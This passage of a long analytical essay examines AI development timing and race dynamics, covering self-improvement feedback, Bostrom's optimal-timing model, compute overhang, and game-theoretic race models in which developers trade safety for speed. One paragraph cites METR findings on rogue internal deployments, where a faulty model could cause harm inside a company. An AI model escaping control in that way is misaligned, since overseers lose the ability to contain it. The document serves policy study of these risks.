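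*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses the same idea as a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for infections. The number compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress becomes harder. Small improvements compound from one development cycle to the next if it is above 1, and die away if it is below 1. The speed of progress is a poor guide to whether the industry is above 1, because progress can be fast for other reasons, such as rising investment, and the number can pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration.

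Cunningham and colleagues conclude from a rough calculation that the loops are not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration by themselves, although they seem to be getting stronger. If that is right, a release in 2026 affects the timing of later advances mainly through investment and imitation, and a similar release a few years later could have a much more lasting effect. They also allow that models may get better at AI research tests without improving at broader work. In that case, higher scores on those tests would be weak evidence that dangerous abilities in other fields were about to arrive.

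Holding back a release would only partly weaken this third mechanism, because the developer's own researchers would still have the model. Releasing it also gives researchers at other companies a better assistant than they would otherwise have.

### State risk and transition risk

In the last row of the table, a later arrival can be less safe than an earlier one. Trammell and Aschenbrenner explain how this can happen by distinguishing two kinds of risk. State risk comes from having a technology. For instance, the longer countries keep nuclear weapons, the more chances there are for a nuclear war. Transition risk comes from developing a new technology, for example by running an experiment that might go disastrously wrong.

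In their simplest model there is only state risk. The hazard δ depends on the level of technology A, and the cumulative hazard is

∫ δ(A) / Ȧ dA,

where Ȧ is the speed at which technology advances. Dividing by the speed gives the time spent at each level. If civilisation takes ten years to pass through a stage where the hazard is 1 percent a year, that stage contributes 0.1 to the cumulative hazard. At twice the speed it takes five years and contributes 0.05. Stopping halfway would be the worst choice of all, because the hazard would continue for ever and a catastrophe would eventually happen.

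This result holds only if the hazard eventually falls towards zero, since otherwise a catastrophe is certain at any speed. Everything that affects the hazard, including the defences, also has to speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which the hazard is A multiplied by a safety factor that shrinks as 1/(1 + t)², regardless of A. If A grows as the square root of 1 + t, the cumulative hazard is 2 and civilisation's chance of survival is 13.5 percent. If A grows as (1 + t) to the power 1.5, the cumulative hazard is infinite and the chance of survival is zero.

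A frontier-pushing AI release looks more like the counterexample than a balanced acceleration, because it brings forward what AI can do while new laws and monitoring networks still arrive at roughly the same time. The imbalance would be smaller if the same models sped up vaccine design or repairs to insecure software.

For transition risk, the answer depends on how the hazard responds to speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner make it proportional to Ȧ raised to a power ζ. Suppose that development goes twice as fast, so that each stage takes half as long:

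- If ζ is 1, the monthly hazard doubles and the total doesn't change. Each experiment carries the same risk whenever it takes place.
- If ζ is 2, the monthly hazard quadruples and the total doubles. This could happen if developers working at high speed have no time to learn from one step before taking the next.
- If ζ is ½, the monthly hazard rises by only 41 percent and the total falls by 29 percent.

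Trammell and Aschenbrenner are optimistic about acceleration partly because they expect richer societies to spend more on safety. Risk would then rise as technology advances and later fall, as pollution has in many rich countries. The benefit in their illustration is small: a sudden ten-year leap forward raises the chance of long-term survival by about 0.7 percentage points, from 65 percent. They also assume that governments strike the best balance between safety and consumption, and concede that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse the result. In a later version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the risk-minimising growth rate is typically positive and may be high.

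Web Smith took this much further in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a commentary for business executives, concluding from the later version that speed is the only way to reduce exposure to danger. But a passage Smith quotes from that version makes an exception. If the hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation, faster growth increases transition risk. In that case, the speed that minimises risk is above zero but limited.

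How much risk delay adds depends on how dangerous the world is without more advanced AI. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* compares its guess that a year's delay lowers AI risk by 1 percentage point with the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of other threats to humanity's survival. Ord puts all natural risks together at about 1 in 10,000 a century, and nuclear war and climate change at about 1 in 1,000 each. On those figures, these threats add about 0.002 percentage points of risk for each year of delay. Delay would plausibly add much risk only if other new technologies, such as engineered pathogens, became very dangerous in the meantime and a well-behaved AI could protect people from them.

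Existing AI can also make the present state dangerous. If current models already help criminals attack hospitals, a pause leaves those models in use for longer. A better model might help defenders, although it might help attackers too.

### Bostrom's case against long delay

Besides extinction risks, the present state includes about 170,000 deaths a day, mostly from disease and ageing. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) uses these deaths to make the strongest case against a long delay. Nick Bostrom is a philosopher who did much to draw attention to the dangers of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He compares developing it to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die.

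Bostrom considers only what would be best for people alive today. In his first model, they would live another 40 years on average without superintelligence. If superintelligence goes well, it cures ageing and they live for about 1,400 years, the life expectancy of someone who permanently has the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If it goes badly, everyone dies immediately. Launching it now raises average life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, where x is the probability of disaster. This is true when x is below about 97 percent.

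A choice between now and never makes delay look worse than it is, so Bostrom then lets safety research reduce the risk over time. If the initial risk is p and research reduces it continuously at rate r, the best time to launch is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

where m₀ is the present death rate of 1/40 a year and m₁ is the later rate of 1/1,400. When the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best time is now.

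With an initial risk of 20 percent, the best delay under the formula is zero if research removes 1 percent of the remaining risk each year, about eight months if it removes 10 percent, two and a half years at 50 percent, and nine or ten months at 99 percent. Long delays make sense only at intermediate rates of progress, because very slow research removes too little risk to justify waiting and very fast research soon removes most of it. They also make sense mainly when the initial risk is high. With an initial risk of 50 percent and research that removes 10 percent a year, the best delay is more than nine years.

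The same model can be used to test whether delay is worthwhile in the worked example, if the 18 percent is the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone. About 0.2 percent of people die during a month's delay. They miss out on a long life because of the delay only if the launch would have gone well, which has an 82 percent chance. Waiting another month is therefore worthwhile if it reduces the risk by more than about 0.16 percentage points. If each month of preparation cuts the cumulative hazard by 3 percent, the risk falls by about half a percentage point, so even people who care only about those now alive should wait. If each month cuts the hazard by 1 percent, they should be roughly indifferent.

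Bostrom adds that people who value the near future more than the distant future should usually wait longer, as should people who wouldn't gamble their remaining years for a higher average payoff. Old and sick people, he argues, have reason to prefer an earlier date than young and healthy people do. His practical advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to move quickly until the capability exists and then pause briefly before full deployment.

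Most of the disagreement concerns future generations, whom Bostrom leaves out. If they count, extinction is a far greater loss than the deaths of those now alive, and a few decades of ordinary deaths weigh much less against it. Bostrom argued in 2003 that even very long delays could be worthwhile on that view if they made extinction less likely. In the 2026 paper, he leaves the question for later work and says that his results don't by themselves support any particular policy. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, still reads the paper as an argument for acceleration. In *Full speed ahead* (2026), he calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

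Bostrom thinks small changes in the length of the final pause before deployment matter more than equally small changes in the date when the capability first exists. A frontier-pushing release that brings that date forward by three months may do little harm if developers still pause. It does much more harm if it also makes them afraid to pause.

### Does holding back create an overhang?

A different objection to delay is that it might not last. While a developer holds back, chip factories keep producing and researchers keep inventing more efficient methods. This creates an overhang, a stock of unused compute or methods that would let capability jump once development resumes. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, used this argument in *Planning for AGI and Beyond* in February 2023. He thought it would be safest for artificial general intelligence, or AGI, to arrive early and then improve slowly,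 partly because an early start would leave less of a compute overhang.

Bostrom includes overhang in a list of ways a pause could backfire. He adds that people would have missed the chance to get used to weaker systems. In the extreme case, a pause might last until anyone could run a dangerous model on a home computer, which would make such models impossible to control.

In Gan's model, growth in compute creates an overhang that can cancel almost half of the delay from slowing capability research. The model covers the period from an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field, which takes 18 months at full speed. The compute available to developers doubles every six months whatever they do. If a developer halves the share it spends on capability research, from 50 to 25 percent, the period lasts 22.1 months, a delay of 4.1 months.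 If compute started at the same level but didn't grow, the period would last 25.5 months, a delay of 7.5 months.

The same equations apply to a complete pause. If the developer stops capability research for the first six months and then resumes at full speed, it has 41 percent more research capacity when it restarts. The pause therefore delays the finish by only 2.4 months, from 18 months to 20.4. Progress is also more sudden, as Altman feared. The second half of the climb, where Gan places most of the danger, takes about 2.5 months instead of 2.9.

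Even so, the pause gives safety researchers more time before every level of capability, with the gain shrinking from six months at the start to 2.4 at the end. The overhang makes things worse on balance only if the added risk from faster development outweighs the benefit of that time. Near the end of the period, development is about 15 percent faster than without the pause. If the risk of each step rises in proportion to speed, each step becomes about 15 percent riskier. In Gan's calibration, 2.4 months of safety research remove about 18 percent of the risk, so the pause still helps slightly. It would not help if safety research were slower or if risk rose more steeply with speed.

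These figures assume that compute keeps growing during a pause, and critics of the overhang argument doubt that it would. Chips are expensive and in short supply, so hardly anyone would leave them idle. If one company cancels a training run, another may rent the same chips and train its own model, which would prevent an overhang but also mean little delay.

The potential for a jump can grow even when chips are scarce, because chips in use aren't necessarily training models. In Gan's model, a company that does less research uses the spare capacity to serve customers and can later switch those chips back to research. It would lose sales by switching, which might make the jump smaller or slower.

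If investors pay for data centres because they expect better models, a pause would reduce construction, and the overhang would be smaller than Gan's model implies. A frontier-pushing release could then have the opposite effect from the one Altman described, because it would put existing compute to use but also attract money for much more. Altman's own plans drew this criticism in 2024, when press reports said he was seeking trillions of dollars to expand chip production. More chips would make any future pause harder to sustain without a jump in capabilities at the end.

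A similar overhang of methods could build up during a ban on large training runs. Researchers could keep finding better designs with small experiments, then combine them in the first large run after the ban. But they often need large experiments to learn which designs work at scale, so the ban would slow this research too.

The overhang argument is also weaker against delaying a release than against pausing research. A company that holds back a finished model can keep using its chips to train the next one. Unreleased capability builds up, so the public experiences a larger jump when the company does release something, and schools, employers and security teams get less practice with intermediate models. But the company's own researchers see every step, so the delay doesn't make progress more sudden for them.

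Altman's conclusion also does not follow solely from the claim that sudden progress is dangerous. If sudden progress is dangerous, developers have reason to avoid large jumps at any time, including those that frontier-pushing releases can produce. Regular small advances would be safer than either a race or a pause followed by a leap.

### Does safety research need frontier models?

Anthropic said that one reason it builds advanced models is to study them. If researchers can only make progress with the most capable systems, time spent on research before those systems exist is less useful. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* gives one reason to think so. Researchers working many years ahead may study the wrong kind of AI, while those working shortly before a dangerous system arrives can be more confident that it will resemble the models they have.

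Bostrom builds the idea into his model, which assumes that safety research makes moderate progress until AGI exists. Progress then becomes very rapid for weeks or months, because researchers can examine the real system and perhaps use it to help them. It stays fast for about a year, then returns to the earlier rate for several years, followed by a long period in which only very hard problems remain. Because of the early burst, in his model it is sometimes better to reach AGI sooner and spend more time with it before deployment.

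A hypothetical example shows what this requires. Suppose safety research cuts the cumulative hazard by 1 percent a month before a capability exists and by 6 percent a month while the developer studies the finished model. On the original schedule, the developer tests the model for three months and then releases it, with a cumulative hazard of 0.2 and an 18.1 percent chance of catastrophe. Now suppose the capability arrives three months early:

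- If the developer keeps the original release date, it has six months with the model instead of three. The chance of catastrophe falls to 15.7 percent.
- If it still tests for three months and releases the model three months early, the chance rises to 18.6 percent.
- If it releases the model as soon as it is ready, the chance rises to 22.0 percent.

Earlier arrival is an advantage only when the developer uses the time gained for safety work. Competition makes this less likely, because a company that reaches a capability early has more to gain by selling it early.

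The argument also supports giving safety researchers access to the best existing models more clearly than it supports building better ones. A university researcher could study a leading company's model if the company allowed it, and this wouldn't move the frontier. Someone has to build each new generation before anyone can study it, but not every safety-minded organisation has to build its own. The models also don't need to be released publicly, except for research on how large numbers of people use or misuse them.

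The example also leaves out any danger from the model while it is still in-house, and METR's findings about rogue deployments suggest that there is some. Longer internal testing gives researchers more time to find faults, but it also extends the period in which a faulty model could cause harm inside the company.

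## Why might a smaller gap make developers less careful?

A developer with a competitor close behind has a reason to release a model sooner instead of spending longer on safety work, so a gap-closing release could increase risk without adding any new capability. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) formalizes this worry in a model that several later papers extend or revise.

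In this model, teams race to build the first AI powerful enough to settle the competition. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. Precautions slow a team down, so a careful team can lose to a less capable but more reckless one. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losing teams' precautions make no difference because those teams never finish their AI.

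A team's payoff is 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, a team is just as happy for a rival to succeed as to succeed itself, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

### How the lead determines safety

Suppose that every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the follower can win by choosing a level just below s − Δ. It then succeeds with a probability of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is (1 − e)s. Overtaking is therefore not worthwhile if s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader chooses the highest safety level that keeps the follower from overtaking:

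s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1.

With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.4, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60 percent. If it chose 0.5, the follower could win with a safety level just under 0.1. Winning that way would probably end in disaster, but at an enmity of 1 the follower considers losing just as bad as disaster, so it would accept even a 10 percent chance of success.

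| Lead | Chance of disaster, enmity 1 | Chance of disaster, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 80 percent | 60 percent |
| 0.4 | 60 percent | 20 percent |
| 0.6 | 40 percent | 0 |

If the follower halves a lead of 0.4, the risk rises by 20 percentage points at an enmity of 1 and by 40 points, from 20% to 60%, at an enmity of 0.5. Lower enmity makes the race safer at every lead in the table, but it also makes the risk more sensitive to changes in the lead, because each point of lead adds 1/e points of safety, where e is enmity. Armstrong and colleagues treat enmity as a free parameter and do not estimate it for real developers.

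A release that pushes the frontier can also shrink the lead. If a follower that is 0.4 behind gains 0.5, it takes over with a lead of only 0.1, and at an enmity of 1 the chance of disaster rises from 60 to 90 percent. The follower would have to gain 0.8 to keep the risk at 60 percent. B's release of 105 in the earlier example also pushed the frontier and shrank the lead.

In this model, capability means a team's ability to build the decisive system, whereas benchmarks test models that already exist. A release affects the race only if it changes that ability or what other teams believe about it.

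Enmity can also change. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a pledge by every developer to donate part of any enormous profits, which gives developers less to fear from losing. If enmity is 1, developers pledge half the prize to causes they all like, and each regards the donation as only 20 percent as bad as a disaster, then the effective enmity falls to 0.56 by the paper's formula. With a lead of 0.4, the chance of disaster falls from 60 to 28 percent.

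### What developers know about their rivals

The lead can influence the leader only if the leader knows about it. In another version of the 2013 model, each team knows its own capability, but knows only that each rival's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and some maximum, μ.

Consider a team with capability x in a race of n teams. A small cut in safety raises its chance of winning. Each extra win is worth es, the difference between succeeding itself and watching a rival with the same safety level succeed. But the cut also makes disaster more likely in the cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

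e(n − 1)s = x(1 − s′),

where s′ is the rate at which safety rises with capability. The solution is s = x/(1 + e(n − 1)), again up to a maximum of 1. Stronger teams take more precautions because they are more likely to be ahead. The actual gap does not appear in the formula.

With two teams and an enmity of 1, a leader with a capability of 0.8 chooses a safety level of 0.4, which means a 60 percent chance of disaster. If its rival secretly improves from 0.4 to 0.6, the leader still wins and chooses the same safety level, so the chance of disaster stays the same.

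Now suppose the rival publishes a model that reveals its capability, and the leader's capability is already known. If the rival is at 0.7, the lead is 0.1, and the chance of disaster rises from 60 to 90 percent. If the rival is at 0.2, the lead is 0.6, and the chance falls to 40 percent. In this example, the release raises the risk if the rival has more than half the leader's capability and lowers it if the rival has less. A release can therefore change the risk even when the developer's capability hasn't changed, and the effect depends on what its rivals had believed.

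In another version of the 2013 model, teams don't even know their own capability. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research at the time was close to this, because organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. Each team then chooses a safety level of μ/(en), up to 1. This version is the safest on average, which suggests that a frontier-pushing release could also add risk by showing which methods work, since that helps every team judge its own chances.

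In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) relax the assumption that the highest score always wins. A team's chance of winning rises with its score at a rate they call decisiveness. If one of two teams has a score 0.4 higher than the other's, after the deduction for safety, it wins about 60 percent of the time at a decisiveness of 1 and 98 percent at 10. When luck matters more, cutting precautions raises a team's chance of winning by less, so teams are more careful. Public knowledge of capabilities is then safer than private knowledge. It is more dangerous only in highly decisive races.

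If they are right, the same gap-closing release would do more harm near the end of a technology's development than early on, when nobody is sure what will work. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on nuclear fission around 1940. By 1942, the American and British governments were much surer that a bomb was feasible, and speed had become the priority.

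Their other historical cases fit the argument less well. They attribute the space race to public information about a close rival. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, and the United States, which had underestimated Soviet progress, hurried its own satellite into orbit by January 1958. But the Americans had just learned that they were behind, so they could equally have been rushing to catch up, and the episode is better evidence that they hurried than that they were careless.

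In the missile race of the same period, the United States overestimated the Soviet Union. Soviet leaders made exaggerated claims about their arsenal without offering proof, and the US Air Force privately expected them to have hundreds of missiles by 1959. In 1961, the Americans discovered that the Soviet Union had 4 missiles, while the United States had 40. Reliable information about the gap might have made the race less intense.

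### Does it matter how many competitors there are?

When capabilities are public in the 2013 model, only the top two teams affect the risk. In the earlier example, C's release at 88 would have no effect, because B, at 90, would still be A's closest rival. Extra teams add risk only by making a close second more likely. With n teams, the average lead is μ/(n + 1), so it is half as large with five teams as with two.

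Averaging over all the capabilities that teams might have gives the overall chance of disaster. With A standing for 1 + e(n − 1), it is:

- when nobody knows any capability, 1 − μ/(en) if μ is below en, and otherwise 0;
- when each team knows only its own capability, 1 − nμ/((n + 1)A) if μ is below A, and otherwise Aⁿ/((n + 1)μⁿ);
- when every capability is public, 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) if μ is below e, and otherwise the same expression plus (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)μⁿ).

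The table uses these formulas with an enmity of 0.5. A higher μ means that capability differences matter more relative to what a team can gain by skimping on safety.

| μ | Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All capabilities public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 50 percent | 78 percent | 67 percent |
| 0.5 | 5 | 80 percent | 86 percent | 83 percent |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 19 percent | 23 percent |
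| 2 | 5 | 20 percent | 44 percent | 45 percent |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 5 percent | 12 percent |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 4 percent | 27 percent |

More teams usually mean more risk, but the last two rows show an exception when teams know only their own capability. In that case, only weak teams take chances, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too, which is less likely with five teams than with two. When capabilities are public, the danger comes from two strong teams being close in capability, and five teams are more likely to include such a pair.

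*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) reaches the opposite conclusion about the number of competitors, finding that two are generally more dangerous than three or more. In its model, every player has a working technology, and the most reckless player determines the chance of catastrophe. Players can loosen restrictions to make their technology stronger, which raises their chance of winning a contest with the others. Two competitors are generally the worst case because, as more join, a small increase in one player's strength becomes less likely to decide the contest. A single developer would be more careful than any group of competitors. In equilibrium, all players choose the same level of restriction, so no gap opens between them.

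The size of this effect depends on how much players value winning. In Polborn's equilibrium condition, the incentive to loosen restrictions is proportional to (N − 1)π/(N(N + π)), where N is the number of players and π is the value of winning relative to the loss from a catastrophe. If π is 0.1, the incentive is about a third weaker with five players than with two. If π is 1, the incentive is equally strong with two players and with three.

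A year later, Polborn co-wrote *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), which presents a model in which more competitors do make the race more dangerous. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of being first to build AGI, while safety lowers the chance of "doom" but delays AGI's arrival. If a fixed amount of resources is split among more firms, the industry as a whole puts more into speed, and AGI is more likely to end in doom when it arrives.

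For example, suppose an industry has 120 units of resources. Two firms with 60 units each might each spend 30 on speed and 30 on safety. Four firms with 30 units each might feel more pressure and each spend 20 on speed and 10 on safety. The industry's total spending on speed rises from 60 to 80, and whichever firm wins has spent 10 on safety instead of 30.

This result concerns the number of firms, so it applies to a gap-closing release only if the release gives a real chance of winning to a firm that had none. It also assumes that the industry's total resources are fixed. A newcomer may bring its own investors, as critics said Anthropic did, and then total resources grow along with the number of firms. Gan, using different assumptions, also finds that more labs make each lab race harder. Polborn's earlier result shows that this is not true in every plausible model.

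### Why companies might race when they expect to lose by it

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a firm can expect to gain from building AGI only if the market is below a critical size. Above that size, the expected value of building AGI is negative, but firms race anyway.

Suppose safe AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it, and doom is worth −400 to every firm. If the chance of doom is 15 percent, the winner's expected payoff is 0.85 × 100 − 0.15 × 400 = 25. If more competition raises the chance to 25 percent, the payoff becomes 75 − 100 = −25, so a firm would prefer that nobody built AGI. But if a rival builds it with the same chance of doom, the firm expects −100, so it would still rather win. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three researchers work, suggests that this could explain why some AI executives warn about the technology and ask for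 regulation, yet still invest billions in it.

Extra resources always bring AGI sooner. They can also make it safer when it arrives if the number of firms is below the critical size, but above that size they make it more dangerous. This is plausibly because a firm that expects to gain from AGI spends part of a larger budget on safety to protect that gain. Once it expects a loss and is racing only to stop others from winning, it spends more of the money on speed. Restricting access to chips could therefore make a small group of leading companies less careful, although it would delay them. Below the critical size, whether extra resources reduce risk overall depends on how valuable that delay is.

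Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, builds a whole model around the incentive to act first. Two players can each deploy AGI worth V at a cost of I. With probability π, the system behaves as its developers intend. Otherwise both players suffer a loss of D. The second player receives a share S of the prize. The expected payoffs are:

- for the player that deploys, (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I;
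- for the player that doesn't, SπV − (1 − π)D.

The disaster term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares them. Deploying first is better whenever V exceeds I/((1 − 2S)π), however bad the disaster would be. But the first player expects to gain overall only when V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π). Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the "suicide region".

Suppose that deployment costs 10 and has an 80 percent chance of going well, that each player would lose 200 if it went badly, and that the winner takes the whole prize. The thresholds for the prize's value are then 12.5 and 62.5. If the prize is worth 50, the player that deploys expects to lose 10 and the other expects to lose 40, so both want to go first. Doubling the loss from a disaster to 400 raises the upper threshold to 112.5 but leaves the lower one at 12.5, so players race at an expected loss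 over a wider range of prize values.

A player that trusts its own system more than its rival's has another reason to hurry. If its own system has an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's has a 70 percent chance, going first lowers the chance of losing 200 from 30 percent to 20 percent. This adds 20 to the advantage of going first. That 20 alone is more than the cost of deployment, so the player would deploy even if the prize were worth nothing. Tan names Amodei, Musk and Altman as executives who have justified speed by their belief that they are safer than their rivals. By the same arithmetic, a developer that thought its rival was more careful would have a reason to hold back.

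The disaster term cancels only because Tan compares deploying first with letting the rival deploy first at that same moment. If the rival would also wait, both could do more safety research and deploy later with a better chance of success. Tan acknowledges that in a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), mutual restraint is stable when the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of going first. That model covers players deciding whether to start a race, while Tan's covers players who are already in one and expect each other to keep racing.

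In Tan's model, a smaller gap matters because it can bring a second developer within reach of deploying AGI. In the example, while reliable monitoring shows that only one developer could deploy soon, that developer can wait until V reaches 62.5. Once a rival could deploy too, the threshold falls to 12.5. Tan also expects verification to become less stabilising as deployment nears, because a laggard that sees its rival about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system. Sharing the prize would reduce that pressure. If the loser received 44 percent, neither developer in the example would have a reason to go first until V reached 112.5, the level at which deployment benefits them jointly.

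### What the models leave out

In the 2013 model, a team's payoff depends on who wins and whether there is a disaster, but not on when advanced AI arrives. Extending the lead from 0.4 to 0.6 therefore appears to be a pure gain, even if the release that extends it makes a dangerous system arrive a year earlier.

The formula for the score shows how much this result depends on the leader's restraint. Bova and colleagues interpret capability as how quickly a firm could build the system without precautions, so a higher score means the system arrives earlier. At an enmity of 1 and with a lead below 1, the leader takes precautions equal to its lead, which brings its final score down to the follower's capability. Under these conditions, strengthening the leader doesn't make AI arrive sooner, because the leader uses its whole advantage for safety, but strengthening the follower does, because the leader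 responds by cutting precautions. A real company that extends its lead by releasing a better model has probably used some of its advantage to go faster. The theoretical model is therefore better evidence that closing a gap can be dangerous than that pushing the frontier is safe.

Models that include time can also weaken the link between closeness and carelessness. In the 2013 model, two teams with equal and known capabilities take no precautions, and disaster is certain. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, where the hazard changes as safety research advances, two tied firms can both pause while the frontier is only slightly above the safety threshold, and race only when it is far above.

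The basic 2013 model also leaves out the risk from losing teams. Only the winner can cause a disaster in it, so a third or fourth company with a dangerous system adds no risk. When Emery-Xu and colleagues make overall safety depend on the loser's precautions too, the race becomes more dangerous. If each of two teams contributes half of the overall safety and enmity is 1, the safety level that teams choose without knowing their capabilities can fall by half. This is because each team bears the full burden of its own precautions but gets only part of the benefit. The basic model therefore underestimates the harm from a gap-closing release that leaves more developers running dangerous tests.

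The follower in the 2013 model also never wins when capabilities are public, so its recklessness does no harm. If luck can let a weaker team win, that team's recklessness could do harm. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models when laggards deploy risky technology, and *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which falling behind led to unsafe choices. To the extent that the risks come from laggards, helping them catch up could make a race safer.

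In all these models, developers also race for one enormous prize. Most AI releases so far have brought their developers a few months of higher sales, and a company that lost its lead one month could regain it the next. Because less is at stake in each of these rounds than in the modeled race, companies have less reason to cut safety testing when their lead shrinks, unless they believe the decisive round has begun.

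Finally, in these models, precautions only slow a developer down or weaken its product. In practice, some precautions also make a product more reliable, and customers may pay for that. A bank choosing between two equally capable AI models might prefer the one with better security testing. A close competitor could therefore give a developer a reason to take more precautions of this kind.

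## When can catching up lower the risk?

A follower can cause a catastrophe without taking the lead, however careful the leader is. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) simulates a follower that starts six months behind the leader and develops at full speed, relying on its own safety knowledge. Once its best system passes a first capability milestone, the follower adds its own hazard to the leader's, and it keeps going after the leader has finished.

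A gap-closing release might make a follower less reckless. A developer that is behind may think it can compete only by taking a dangerous shortcut, and catching up would remove that reason to take one. However, the leader may take fewer precautions as its lead shrinks.

### When a laggard gambles

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model states competing over risky technologies that matter for security, such as AI. Each state can deploy a technology now or wait until it has learned how to reduce the risks, which both sides share. The effect of catching up depends on how hostile the states are and how capable the laggard is:

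- If hostility is moderate or the laggard is weak, the laggard doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up. Catching up therefore raises the shared risk.
- If hostility is high and the laggard is fairly close to the leader, the laggard cuts corners to gamble for an advantage. Catching up then lowers the shared risk.

A simple invented example reproduces this pattern. The payoffs are those of the 2013 race model: 1 for winning, 0 for a disaster and 1 − e for a rival's win. Suppose that if the follower waits, the leader wins safely. If the follower deploys now, disaster occurs with probability d, and otherwise each side has an equal chance of winning. Waiting is worth 1 − e to the follower, and deploying is worth (1 − d)(1 − e/2). The follower therefore deploys if

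d < e/(2 − e).

A developer will accept a risk of up to 33 percent at an enmity of 0.5 and up to 67 percent at 0.8. Suppose also that a follower has to skip more safety work the further behind it is. Deploying now then carries an 80 percent risk if the follower is far behind, 40 percent if it is close behind and 10 percent if it is level with the leader.

| Follower's position | Risk it creates, enmity 0.5 | Risk it creates, enmity 0.8 |
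|---|---|---|
| Far behind | 0 (waits) | 0 (waits) |
| Close behind | 0 (waits) | 40 percent (deploys) |
| Level | 10 percent (deploys) | 10 percent (deploys) |

When a close follower catches up with the leader, the risk rises from 0 to 10 percent at an enmity of 0.5 but falls from 40 to 10 percent at an enmity of 0.8. The follower still deploys early, but it no longer has to cut as many corners to compete.

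The example also shows why partial catching up can be dangerous. At an enmity of 0.8, a release that takes a follower from far behind to close behind raises the risk from 0 to 40 percent, because the follower now has a gamble worth taking. Many gap-closing releases leave the follower some way behind, so they could raise the risk even where catching up fully would lower it.

The example treats the leader as perfectly safe, but a leader that loses its lead may start to hurry. If its own risk rose above 33 percent as a result, that would cancel the whole benefit of the follower catching up. People who disagree about whether catching up is good for safety may therefore be disagreeing about which developer is more dangerous, a leader under pressure or a follower with little to lose.

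Stafford, Trager and Dafoe also find that making a technology safer can reduce risk less than expected, or even increase it, when competitors have been too cautious to deploy it. In the example, a close follower with an enmity of 0.5 waits because a 40 percent risk is too high. If safety research cuts that risk to 30 percent, the follower deploys, and the shared risk rises from 0 to 30 percent. With an enmity of 0.8, the follower would have deployed anyway, so the same research lowers the shared risk from 40 percent to 30. Giving safety methods to a follower is most clearly useful when it would deploy without them.

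Two American companies that hire each other's staff probably feel less enmity than two hostile governments do. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. That wouldn't take extreme hostility, since in the example a follower with an enmity of 0.2 would accept a risk of up to 11 percent.

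A leader might also help a laggard catch up in some fields in return for restraint in others. *The IAEA Solution* models a bargain in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries. (The International Atomic Energy Agency promotes civilian uses of nuclear technology and checks that states don't divert it to weapons.) For example, an AI leader might share its drug discovery tools with a rival that agrees not to build autonomous hacking systems.

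A leader can persuade a laggard not to race by sharing technology, even where offering money wouldn't work. The laggard may doubt that the leader will keep paying once the danger of a race has passed, but shared technology preserves the laggard's ability to resume racing, which gives the leader a reason to keep its word. Neither side needs perfect monitoring. When the rewards of being ahead are high, however, this bargain can prevent a race only if the gap is neither too large nor too small. This is probably because a laggard far behind can't credibly threaten to race, while one that is almost level has too good a chance of winning to give up.

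### An experiment with paired players

Most claims about how laggards behave come from theory. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), Fernández Domingos and Han tested some of these claims on people recruited through Prolific, a website for research participants. Each participant played a company in a technology race against one other participant. The main analysis covers 338 people and 2,888 decisions.

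In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also paid more each round. Players earned 1 unit each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If only one chose Unsafe, that player earned 2.4 units and the other earned 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, which gives an average of nine. The player who had gone furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

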